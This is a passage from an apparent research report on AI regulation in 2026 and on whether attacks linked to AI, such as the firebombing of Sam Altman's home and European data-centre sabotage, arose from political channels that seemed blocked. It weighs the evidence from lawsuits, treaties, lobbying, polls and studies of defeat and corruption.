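California's suit looks stronger because it concerns something that has already happened. Private plaintiffs who sue under the state's unfair competition law must generally show that they have lost money or property, which is hard for a possible future catastrophe. The attorney general doesn't have to meet that test. A judge might also decide that halting a whole industry is a job for legislators.

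Both cases were only weeks old in early December, so nobody could tell how responsive the courts would be. A lawsuit can have an effect even if the plaintiffs don't ultimately win. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, used litigation to delay construction. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents.

### International agreements

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Most binding rules are national or regional. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and binds only countries that ratify it.

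International meetings have focused less on safety since Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift toward sovereignty, investment and adoption, though it also reports an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to reverse this drift. On November 30, 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue the compact while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus, so any large member can refuse to agree. Nobody had signed the compact by early December,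 though it could still lead to a treaty.

Individuals have less influence over treaty talks than over other political channels. An American can lobby a senator to support a treaty but has no vote in China, whose government would have to agree to a worldwide halt. Chinese citizens cannot vote that government out either. A treaty is still possible, because rival governments have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before, usually after years of negotiation.

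### Lobbying, elections and capture

Some advocates think Congress has been slow because the industry controls it. Abrams reports that some of the largest technology companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months before the 2026 midterms. They had nearly doubled their lobbying since 2020. But they also lobby about taxes, trade and competition law, so the total doesn't measure what they spent to fight AI safety rules.

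Election money is more clearly about AI. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs that opposes strict state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. The industry is divided, but the side that wants lighter rules started with far more money.

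Spending shows that companies are trying to influence policy, but evidence of capture would be cases where officials served the industry and would otherwise have acted differently. SB 1047 is a possible case, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it before Newsom vetoed it. But prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it too, and a reasonable person could share Newsom's objection. The RAISE Act is better evidence. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation. The final law reduced it to $1 million after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that industry groups had sought.

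The fight over the White House's AI testing order is mixed evidence about how open politics is to people who want AI restrained. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* recounts that for several days David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, and Elon Musk seemed to have successfully lobbied to kill the order, but Trump then signed it. Sacks and Musk lost despite having access that no safety advocate could match, although the signed order made testing voluntary.

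The industry has lost other fights that it would have won if it had captured the government. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws almost unanimously, three large states regulated frontier developers, and by December the leading federal bills had dropped the override that many companies wanted. On the evidence so far, companies have more success weakening rules than preventing them.

They have arguments as well as money. Fifty sets of state rules could be expensive to follow, particularly for small developers, and might conflict with one another. Federal agencies also know things that states don't, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cybersecurity and in biological and nuclear weapons. Early rules may also target the wrong danger. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification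 of AI systems, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." Capitol Releases quotes him among the supporters of the FRONTIER Act.

These arguments favor one flexible national standard, which need not be weak, but how much it would restrain anyone depends on the details. Commenting on one federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to evaluate models has real force only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with new releases. It adds that the government could perhaps test the models of roughly five leading companies faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

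Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation." The companies may be worried about their own products. They may also want to help write rules they can live with, since Axios reports that the leading companies cooperated with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures. An observer can't tell these motives apart from the request alone, but can learn more from whether a company still supports a bill that would cost it money or let the government stop a release.

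### Trust in government and AI companies

Many Americans doubt that anyone will regulate AI well. Abrams cites polls in which only 31 percent trust their government to regulate it responsibly, among the lowest shares in the world. In Anthropic's first Public Record survey, published in June 2026, just 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how people develop and use AI. Abrams also cites a January 2026 poll in which voters agreed by two to one that the Trump administration was too close to big technology companies.

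The three results measure different things. A person who distrusts AI companies may still be confident that Congress will step in, so this distrust doesn't show that people think politics is closed to them. The 31 percent figure is closer to a measure of perceived closure, but people can distrust the government because they think it is incompetent or fear it will regulate too much. The question about closeness to technology companies comes nearest to measuring a belief in capture. None of the three measures whether people think that voting, lobbying or suing could change AI policy, which a test of the blocked-channel explanation would need to measure.

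General distrust of government, rather than distrust specific to AI regulation, may account for much of the 31 percent. In 2025, only 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to Abrams.

Voters are also asking the government to act despite their distrust. A poll that Hashim and colleagues describe found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

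### Closed, slow and lost

The same political channel can work for one demand and be nearly useless for another. The table compares a moderate demand, for published safety plans and outside audits, with a demand to stop developing more powerful AI.

| Channel | Safety plans and audits | A halt to more powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Slow: strong bills, no floor vote | Slow, with little support so far |
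| States | Mostly won in three states; broad liability lost in 2024 | Probably beyond any one state's power |
| White House | Won as voluntary promises; closed to outsiders on the details of model review | Refused so far |
| Local votes | Little effect | Can stop a building but not a model |
| Courts | Undecided | Undecided, with poor odds |
| International talks | Slow: compact proposed for 2027 | Almost closed for now |

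Supporters of a halt have some reason to say that politics is not working for them. But they have not yet persuaded most legislators, which is different from being refused a hearing. Their political standing also changed quickly in 2026. In the spring, the main federal proposals would have restricted state regulators. By November, a candidate to lead the Senate was campaigning on a ban on self-improving AI.

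Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 may still see the federal bills as too late, because even the strongest would mostly take effect in the second half of 2028 or later.

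## Do the attacks linked to AI fit the blocked-channel explanation?

The attacks linked to AI so far fit the blocked-channel explanation only loosely. If blocked channels drove the attackers, they should have tried lawful politics and lost hope in it, or at least have said it was useless. The man whom prosecutors accuse of attacking Sam Altman's home wrote extensively about extinction, but no published account shows him lobbying anyone or joining a march. The anarchists who sabotage AI sites in Europe mostly reject the state that would have to pass any law. Almost all the evidence comes from police, prosecutors, reporters and the attackers' own statements, and no trial has tested it.

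### A theory of AI and political violence

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) cites a recent theory of how AI could create the conditions for political violence. The theory sorts grievances about AI into three kinds. Economic grievances concern lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and the electricity and water that data centers use. Political grievances concern governments that fail to control AI, or that use it for surveillance and war. Personal grievances include isolation, a lost sense of identity, and injuries that people blame on chatbots.

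According to the theory, an "accountability gap" makes all of these more dangerous. When an algorithm denies someone's benefits claim, the person may find nobody who made the decision. Under the theory, their anger should then turn toward a visible target, such as an executive or a building. The theory also includes a "tempo problem." ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while legislatures, courts and regulators take years or decades to adapt to a new technology. People harmed in the meantime come to see lawful routes as closed, and under the theory they are often right.

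Fear of extinction is a special case because the harm hasn't happened yet. According to the theory, this fear leads to violence only when a person believes that the threat is real and that lawful routes are too slow, captured or weak to stop it in time.

The theory rests on historical comparisons, and nobody has tested it against data. Under the theory, these conditions are necessary for violence but not sufficient, since hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and only a handful have allegedly acted on them violently. Calling the conditions necessary is still a strong claim, and it is hard to test because the grievances are so broad. One of the theory's models is an April 2026 warehouse fire in California, although the worker whom prosecutors accuse of setting it complained about his pay and didn't mention AI.

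The accountability gap doesn't fit the two best-known American cases well, because opponents knew whom to blame. Altman runs OpenAI and defends its plans in public, and the Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson openly supported a data center. The tempo problem is more useful, since it explains why someone might treat a slow channel as a closed one, much like the impatient groups Crenshaw described. But everyone who worries about AI faces the same slow institutions, so the tempo problem can't explain why a particular person turns violent.

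The table sets out what is publicly known about the main cases.

| Case | Lawful action beforehand | Said that lawful action was futile? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Altman's home | Online posts and essays by the accused | Not clearly; he wrote that it was time to act |
| Shooting at Gibson's home | Unknown | Not in the note left there |
| Disappearance of Sam Kirchner | Protests, along with unlawful but nonviolent blockades | Reportedly gave up on nonviolence |
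| Anarchist sabotage in Europe | Unknown | Rejects the state on principle |

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and allegedly threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearm charges.

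He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder on May 5 (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). On July 8 a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). When the judge set that date, no court had weighed the evidence. He may have had help. Maxwell reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf (*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

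Whether the attack was terrorism depends on its purpose. Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney, said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), includes this condition, but some news reports left it out. The release also describes a document that police found on Moreno-Gama, which called for killing AI executives and investors and asked others to join him. If he wrote it and meant it, the attack was aimed at an audience beyond Altman and had a political purpose. His lawyers dispute this and call the attack a property crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

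Moreno-Gama had easy access to a lawful campaign. About two years before the attack, he joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. In its statement on the attack, PauseAI (2026) says he posted 34 messages in that time and had no role in the group. Fortune (2026) describes PauseAI as a worldwide grassroots movement with local chapters, so he could probably have done much more than post. He also tried to persuade people by publishing essays and recommending a book on extinction risk.

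On December 3, 2025, he told other members of PauseAI's server that "we are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. According to The Decoder, a moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. His message could mean that he had given up on lawful politics, or equally that he was frustrated with people who only talked online. A march would also have addressed that frustration.

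The best evidence about his thinking is an interview he gave in late January to Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI. Its reporters found him on another Discord server, where he was asking whether he would be banned for talking about violence. He told them he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs," a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. But when the interviewer asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent." He also thought that if more people knew what he knew, they would band together to stop AI.

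In January he seems to have doubted that violence would work and to have had some hope of persuading people. By April, if the prosecutors are right, he had decided to set an example for others to follow. In the model described earlier, a person can switch from lawful action to violence because lawful action looks worse or because violence looks better. The published evidence better supports the second explanation. He told the interviewer it was interesting that many people had been able to excuse what Mangione did, and in an Emerson College poll taken days after Thompson's death, 41 percent of voters under 30 did call the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Nothing published shows that he became more pessimistic about lawful politics between January and April.

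This evidence is far from conclusive, since a person planning an attack has good reason to mislead a reporter. Federal politics also looked more closed in the spring of 2026 than it did by December. The White House was still fighting state AI laws, and the strongest bills in Congress did not yet exist. Someone who concluded in April that Washington would do nothing would have been too pessimistic, but not unreasonable.

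### The shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly after midnight on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots into Gibson's home and left a note that read "No Data Centers." Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data center project in his district. The timing and the note make a political motive likely, but Lubrano named no suspect when writing in May. Until a court establishes who fired the shots, nobody can say whether that person had ever spoken at a council meeting or thought doing so was pointless.

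The residents who opposed the project had access to political channels. They had been protesting and were losing, which is closer to defeat than to exclusion. Lubrano cites the case as an example of violence by people without ties to any ideology or network. That may be right, but it is hard to know without a suspect.

Other local officials have faced threats too. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported in September that police were also arresting residents at public meetings. Some of those arrests may have been justified, but a resident who watches police lead a neighbor out of a meeting may conclude that the council doesn't want to hear from either of them, even in a year when voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure.

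### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner is the closest fit to the sequence that the blocked-channel explanation predicts, but his case involves no known attack on an AI company. He co-founded Stop AI, which uses nonviolent civil disobedience to seek a permanent ban on superhuman AI. Its members protested and blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them, including Kirchner.

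In November 2025, according to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member who would not give him access to the group's money. He reportedly also said that the time for nonviolence had passed for him. The group expelled him and told the police it feared he might get a weapon. On November 21, members found his home unlocked and empty, and OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after receiving a report of a threat.

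Kirchner had protested for more than a year, with several arrests but no ban to show for it, so he may well have lost hope in protest. But his remark doesn't explain why he had changed his mind, and the public learned of it from people he had just fallen out with. The quarrel over money and his erratic behavior could also point to a personal crisis. The other members had seen the same protests fail and responded to his remark by calling the police.

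### Sabotage in Europe

European anarchists have attacked technology far more often than anyone in the United States has. Lubrano lists a November 2025 arson attack on an AI data center under construction in France. In January 2026 a network called the Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin. The group said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and the energy that AI data centers consume. In April other cells claimed attacks in Italy and France, saying they opposed the links between technology, research and war.

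These groups belong to a tradition that sees technology as a way for the state and "techno-elites" to control everyone else. A stronger AI regulator would not satisfy them, because they also oppose giving the state more power. They are anti-system groups, and Aksoy and Carter found no evidence that voting rules affect whether such groups emerge. If a lack of regulation were the main cause, there should also be less sabotage in the European Union, which has stricter AI rules than the United States.

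Some of their complaints are more specific. The French saboteurs accused the data center company of helping to develop surveillance tools and weapons for use in Gaza and at borders. People can campaign lawfully against those things, and many do. A ban on such work might remove one reason for an attack, but the attackers would probably still want to attack. The Vulkangruppe has been active since 2011 and attacked railways and power lines long before most people had heard of generative AI.

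On April 3, 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people between 1978 and 1996. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and, Lubrano reports, wanted to destroy modern technological society. Kaczynski argued in his manifesto that industrial society could not be reformed. Anyone who accepts this starts from the belief that lawful channels are closed, rather than learning it from a failed campaign, and no new law could prove them wrong.

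### Incidents later in 2026

According to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), protesters ransacked an AI lab in September 2026 and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centers. The graffiti included no demand for a law and doesn't show whether the protesters had ever asked for one. People in a crowd may also do things none of them had planned, so the incident is weak evidence of what any one of them believed about politics.

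Other incidents have little to do with politics. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco police arrested two people over a shot allegedly fired toward the same property. They were suspected of negligently discharging a gun, which doesn't imply a political motive. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who told Anthropic's chatbot that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking, out of frustration with its answers. Counting him among "anti-AI threats" would make the problem look bigger without helping to explain its causes.

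### Alarming rhetoric

Some critics blame the attack on Altman's home on people who warn that AI will kill everyone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has long argued that such warnings can radicalize their audience. She also noted that Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Garry's List, a political site hostile to what it calls "AI doomerism," mentions his posts and the book he recommended, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, immediately before describing the attack. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

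The critics are right that Moreno-Gama got his beliefs from other people. He told Longview Investigations that the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, and other safety advocates drew him in. He thought the other side mostly had no good response. By January he believed extinction was nearly certain, according to Garry's List. Someone who had never heard these arguments would be very unlikely to attack Altman to prevent extinction.

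Advocates reply that they have always opposed violence. PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, all condemned the attack. Garry's List objects that PauseAI had given Moreno-Gama six "community roles" on its Discord server and deleted his messages after the attack. This doesn't necessarily contradict PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the organization, because a Discord role can be just a label next to a username.

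A stronger reply is that the warnings may be true. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. If he is even roughly right, keeping quiet would also be dangerous. Activists are not the only source of this rhetoric, since heads of AI companies have issued similar warnings.

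Critics can make a stronger case from Yudkowsky's best-known proposal. In a 2023 essay for Time, he called for an international ban on training very powerful AI and said governments should enforce it by bombing an illegal data center if necessary. He was writing about states enforcing an agreement, as they might against a secret nuclear program, not about private attacks. But a reader could conclude from the essay that the danger justifies force and ignore that he was proposing it only for governments.

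Rhetoric and closed channels are largely compatible explanations. The theory that Lubrano cites requires a person both to believe in the threat and to think that nobody will stop it lawfully, and alarming language could affect either belief. For example, "AI may kill everyone, and Congress is voting on a bill in March" gives a frightened reader something lawful to do, while "AI will kill everyone, and politicians are bought" does not. If the blocked-channel explanation is right, the claim about politicians is more dangerous than the claim about extinction, which critics of the rhetoric usually focus on.

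Almost everyone who has heard these warnings has attacked nobody, so rhetoric is no better than closure at explaining why one particular person acted.

### Ideology and personal crisis

Older anti-technology ideology explains the European sabotage better than blocked channels do. Lubrano describes anti-technology extremism as a view, held across the usual political lines, that technology is a single system threatening humanity and the planet and that time to stop it is running out. It has attracted anarchists, eco-fascists on the far right and, in Latin America, eco-extremists who killed a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico in 2011.

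Moreno-Gama also thought time was short, but his aim seems to have been narrower. The beliefs he described in January concerned advanced AI, not electricity or railways. A username from *Dune* is weak evidence of an ideology. If he wanted only AI stopped, a law or treaty could in principle have achieved that. That makes his case a better test of the blocked-channel explanation than any of the European ones, though the evidence so far is thin.

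His lawyers offer a third explanation. In April his public defender said he was autistic and in a mental health crisis, and in July she said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco reports that the court heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, though the defense was not seeking it at that stage. Autism alone would not explain the attack, since the vast majority of autistic people are not violent. Psychosis could explain much of it, because it can distort a person's beliefs about danger and other people.

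The FBI's local chief said the attack was planned and targeted, and the interviewer from Longview Investigations found Moreno-Gama "earnest" and "cogent" in January. Neither point rules out psychosis, because people can make plans while psychotic and the interview took place more than two months before the attack. A diagnosis wouldn't make his politics irrelevant either. A person in crisis might attack a neighbor, a relative or nobody, so his beliefs about AI would still help explain why he allegedly chose Altman.

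### How little a few cases can show

The two American attacks in April 2026 seem to have had different complaints behind them, one about a local building project and the other about human extinction. They came four days apart, which made them look like the start of a wave, but with numbers this small, clusters also appear by chance. If attacks linked to AI happened at random at an average rate of two a year, about one year in seven would have four or more, even with no change in politics. Anyone looking for a cause in such a year could easily find a plausible one, such as a stalled bill or a frightening new book.

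No one has a reliable count either. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, because existing databases list such attacks under labels like "anarchist" or "right-wing." According to Europol figures he quotes, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. Those figures don't show how many of the attacks were about technology, let alone AI.

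Even a perfect count of attackers would lack a comparison group, such as the other members of PauseAI's server. If members who had given up on politics were no more likely to threaten violence than those who were still hopeful, believing that political channels are blocked would seem unimportant, regardless of what Moreno-Gama thought.

His own case could still become clearer. Investigators have the full document that police say he was carrying, and a trial might make his private messages public. These could show whether he ever wrote to a legislator, whether he followed the fights over AI bills, and whether he gave up on legislation before he began planning or only looked for a justification afterward.

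## What could a failed AI law, a stalled treaty or a captured regulator change?

A political setback could lead to an attack if someone took it as proof that lawful political channels are closed and then decided that violence would work better. Researchers have fair evidence that setbacks change what people believe about politics, but much less evidence that those beliefs lead to attacks, and none of that concerns AI. If an AI law fails or a treaty stalls, some supporters will most likely give up and others will change tactics. A captured regulator is probably more dangerous, because it also gives people a reason to distrust the next lawful attempt.

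### A failed law

Suppose a strong AI safety bill falls three votes short in the Senate. Its supporters know how many votes they need and, because about a third of senators face election every two years, when they can next try to change the result. They may be bitterly disappointed, but the vote gives them little reason to think the political channel is closed. The suffragettes suspended most of their militancy while Parliament still seemed likely to pass a bill, which suggests that a real prospect of winning can restrain even people who have already used violence.

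A federal ban on state AI rules would close the channel that has worked best for advocates, who have won laws in three states and none in Congress. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban in 2025. Had it passed, a later Congress could have repealed it, but ten years is effectively permanent to someone who expects dangerous AI in three. If Congress replaced the state rules with stronger federal ones, advocates would lose the state channel but gain most of what they had used it for.

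Losing influence may also be worse than never having had it. Dyrstad and Hillesund write in *Contentious Politics in the US* that, in conflict research, the risk of war is higher when an already poor group loses political influence. But that research is about groups with a strong shared identity, such as ethnic groups. People who worry about AI have little in common with such groups, so this is weak evidence about how they would react.

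Anger at losing doesn't seem to be enough to make people support violence. Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris tested this in *Angry losers?* (2026) with experiments after the American elections of 2022 and 2024, on 705 and 1,077 supporters of parties that had just lost. Some participants read a news report of the defeat that included angry or worried reactions from other people, then described their own feelings. The rest read an unrelated article in 2022 and a plain report of the result in 2024. The emotional version made people angrier and more worried but, contrary to the researchers' predictions, did not increase their support for political violence or weaken their support for democratic norms.

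Everyone in these experiments had lost, so the experiments tested the effect of strong feelings about a defeat rather than the effect of defeat itself. They could also have missed a small effect, and an average result is weak evidence about the rare person who might attack someone. The participants could expect another election within a few years, so their situation was more like a narrow loss in the Senate than a ten-year ban.

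How politicians describe a defeat may matter more than how angry it makes people. In *Sore Losers*, Piazza (2022) compared democracies where losing parties accepted election results with those where they didn't. He used data on domestic attacks in more than 100 democracies from 1970 to 2018, and surveys in 30 democracies from 2017 to 2020. The table gives the figures from *The sore loser effect*, his summary in The Conversation.

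| Response of the losing parties | Domestic attacks per year | Citizens who think terrorism can be justified |
|---|---|---|
| All accept the result | About 0.5 | About 9% |
| A main losing party rejects it | About 5 | About 27% |
| All reject it | More than 10 | About a third |

Piazza left out democracies with electoral irregularities, so in the cases he studied, the elections had worked and losing politicians told their supporters otherwise. This is some of the best evidence that believing a political channel is closed can contribute to terrorism even when it is open. In his example, two men came to believe that Joe Biden stole the 2020 presidential election, and federal authorities charged them in 2021 with planning a bombing.

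The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because politicians may be more likely to reject election results in countries that are already hostile and violent. Piazza adjusted for each country's history of political violence, its wealth and the stability of its government, but such adjustments are never complete. An election also decides who governs, so losing one matters more than losing a vote on a single bill.

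If a similar effect exists for legislation, advocates could influence it by how they describe a defeat. After losing a fair vote, they could say "we were three votes short and will try again after the election" or "the industry bought the Senate." The second statement would give supporters a reason to abandon a political channel that still works. If the industry had bought the votes, advocates would need to say so, but they could also give the evidence and explain what people can lawfully do about it.

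### A stalled treaty

An AI treaty could stall because talks never start, because one large country blocks the text, or because governments sign something too weak to matter. The closest precedent is the 2009 UN climate summit in Copenhagen. Campaigners called it the last chance to save the planet and put a lot of money, work and hope into it, but governments failed to agree on a strong binding treaty.

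The climate movement shrank at first after the Copenhagen summit. One organizer quoted in *Narrating political opportunities* (de Moor and Wahlström, 2019) said that climate activism in Europe "completely collapsed." Campaigners talked of a "Copenhagen hangover" or "Copenhagen depression," and many proposed never organizing around a climate summit again. Activism moved back to the local and national level. Groups began to reunite at the Warsaw summit in November 2013, when a broad coalition walked out to protest the influence of fossil fuel companies.

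The movement's tactics had also changed by the time it prepared for the Paris summit of 2015. Some organizations that had stayed away from radical action in Copenhagen, including Greenpeace, now supported moving away from lobbying negotiators. Many groups expected to condemn the summit's result and wanted to "have the last word" by protesting after the summit ended. They also planned Red Lines, an act of civil disobedience that would symbolically block the negotiators inside the conference center. Two weeks before the summit, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris and the French government banned protests. The organizers moved Red Lines to a less sensitive site in the city center and went ahead.

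After Copenhagen, some people left, many worked closer to home, and several years later the organizers who remained or came back were more willing to break the law peacefully. This loosely resembles the simulation by Thomas and colleagues, in which repeated failure left most protesters inactive but inclined toward radical tactics. But civil disobedience is very different from terrorism, and Copenhagen may not fully explain the change, since the coalition's first plans came from French groups, which tend to be more radical because French politics is relatively closed to protesters.

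The study also can't show whether anyone turned to violence. De Moor and Wahlström sat in on meetings of the two main coalitions for about a year and a half and carried out 31 interviews. The people they spoke to were organizers still willing to work openly on a climate summit six years after the failure, so the study would have missed anyone who had given up on politics or gone underground.

Not everyone remembered Copenhagen as a defeat. Avaaz, a large online campaign group, said it had helped bring world leaders to the summit and put $100 billion "on the table," and that its membership and donations grew afterward. It went on to try to influence the Paris negotiations. Other activists said they had never expected anything from the Copenhagen talks and were disappointed by the weakness of their own movement. But the account that came to dominate was that the UN process was to blame. The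 researchers suggest this version was more appealing because it let activists see themselves as having learned from a mistake rather than having failed.

The lesson was also hard to question, because organizers could say "no Copenhagen again" without explaining what they meant, and anyone who disagreed risked looking naive. Newer activists who had never been to Copenhagen repeated it in meetings. In this way, people who have never tried a channel can come to believe it is closed.

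The belief made the movement slower to recognize a new opportunity. Before Paris, the UN had stopped trying to impose a single policy on every country and asked each government to draft its own climate commitments. Campaigners could have lobbied their own governments over these drafts, but the two researchers found no sign that either coalition did. Organizers knew about the change but took it as further proof that the summit was pointless. After a failed AI treaty, advocates could make the same mistake if they concluded that politics was hopeless and overlooked a state legislature ready to act.

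Advocates can also prepare for a summit to fail. Before the Paris climate summit, one French group decided to call it "a very important summit" rather than the last chance, and to use it mainly to build the movement. AI campaigners could describe the British proposal for a Manchester Compact in a similar way. This would be harder for those who believe that only a few years remain, because they would have to describe the talks as less decisive than they think they are. The climate movement took about four years to regroup after Copenhagen, which is longer than some AI campaigners expect to have. But climate campaigners had also said that time was running out, and most of those who stayed found reasons to carry on when the deadline passed.

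### A captured regulator

Someone who finds out that a regulator works for the industry can expect to lose next time too, however good their case is, while someone who loses a fair vote can still expect the next vote to be fair. There may also be less point in persuading Congress to pass a new law if the same officials will enforce it.

This example uses invented numbers to compare an ordinary defeat with evidence of capture. An advocate repeatedly asks a regulator to require stricter tests of AI models. Each request has a 20 percent chance of success if the regulator is fair and a 1 percent chance if it is captured. At first the advocate thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator is captured. The table shows how a person who reasons perfectly would update these beliefs.

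| What the advocate has seen | Believed chance of capture | Believed chance that the next request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 18% |
| One defeat | 12% | 18% |
| Five defeats in a row | 24% | 15% |
| Ten defeats in a row | 48% | 11% |
| Leaked emails that make capture 90% likely | 90% | 3% |

One defeat barely changes the likelihood that the regulator is captured, because even a fair regulator usually refuses. After ten defeats, capture is about as likely as not. The leaked emails raise the likelihood far more than ten defeats do, and would do so even if the advocate had never lost. Real people may suspect capture after fewer than ten defeats, particularly if everyone around them already believes in it.

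People could also suspect capture before a regulator does anything wrong. Abrams notes that the chief executives of Apple and Nvidia traveled to China with President Trump in May 2026, and that Trump later said he planned to discuss government investment in major AI companies with their leaders. If the government owned shares in those companies, it would profit from their growth and might be reluctant to restrain them. It could also use its shares to demand safer behavior, but the public would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so.

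Little research connects regulatory capture with violence, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of corruption. The Loop's *How corruption drives political participation* reports that politically sophisticated citizens tend to become resigned when they see corruption everywhere, while citizens with less education and less interest in politics are more likely to feel outrage and to act outside political institutions. If that holds for AI, the people who follow AI policy most closely might be more likely to give up than to escalate.

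Reactions may also depend on whether people already feel like outsiders. In Indonesia, news of corruption raised the vote for Islamist parties by up to 8.5 percentage points in villages where most people belonged to ethnic minorities, according to the University of Padua's *Corruption and Extremism*. Similar news had no effect or reduced that vote in areas where the ethnic majority predominated. Voting for a party is lawful, so this is evidence about anger with mainstream politics rather than violence.

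Using African survey data, Gillanders and van der Werff found that people who had paid a bribe were more accepting of political violence, even after adjusting for how common corruption and violence were locally and how legitimate people thought the police and courts were. This finding may not apply to a captured AI regulator, because few people would ever deal with one, whereas an official who demands a bribe harms someone personally.

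The best evidence about actual attacks comes from *Bribes and Bombs* (Meierrieks and Auer, 2024), a study of 175 countries from 1970 to 2018. More corrupt countries could have more terrorism simply because terrorists bribe officials. To address this, the study predicted each country's corruption from the average in other countries with similar incomes in the same part of the world. France's group, for example, includes Germany and Spain but not Bulgaria or the United States. Terrorists in France are unlikely to have much effect on corruption in Germany.

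Using this method, the researchers found that corruption led to more terrorism. Where attacks are already common, a rise of 0.1 on the study's 0-to-1 corruption scale would roughly double them. The simpler comparison, without the prediction step, implies that attacks would increase by only about 10 percent. This large gap is a reason to doubt the exact size of the effect. The predicted effect could also be too high if another shock shared by neighboring countries, such as an economic crisis, raises both corruption and terrorism. The researchers adjusted for several such shocks and still found that corruption had an effect.

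The study's tests of how corruption leads to terrorism matter more for the blocked-channel explanation than the size of the effect. Corruption made access to health care and education less equal and weakened the armed forces and the state's control of its territory, all of which were associated with more terrorism. But the researchers found no evidence that corruption reduced political accountability or increased protest, their two measures of political dissatisfaction. Corruption may therefore cause terrorism mainly by making attacks easier. In 2004, for example, suicide bombers bribed their way onto two Russian aircraft and killed 90 people. The capture of an AI regulator would not give attackers that kind of access.

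Accountability and protest are poor measures of whether people think lawful politics is hopeless, since someone who has lost all hope may stop protesting. The study therefore doesn't show that this belief is harmless, but it does mean that nobody can cite the link between corruption and terrorism as proof that capture would lead to attacks. Capture can also happen without bribery, for example when a regulator hopes to work for a company they oversee or relies on its engineers for information.

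### How many attacks could a setback add?

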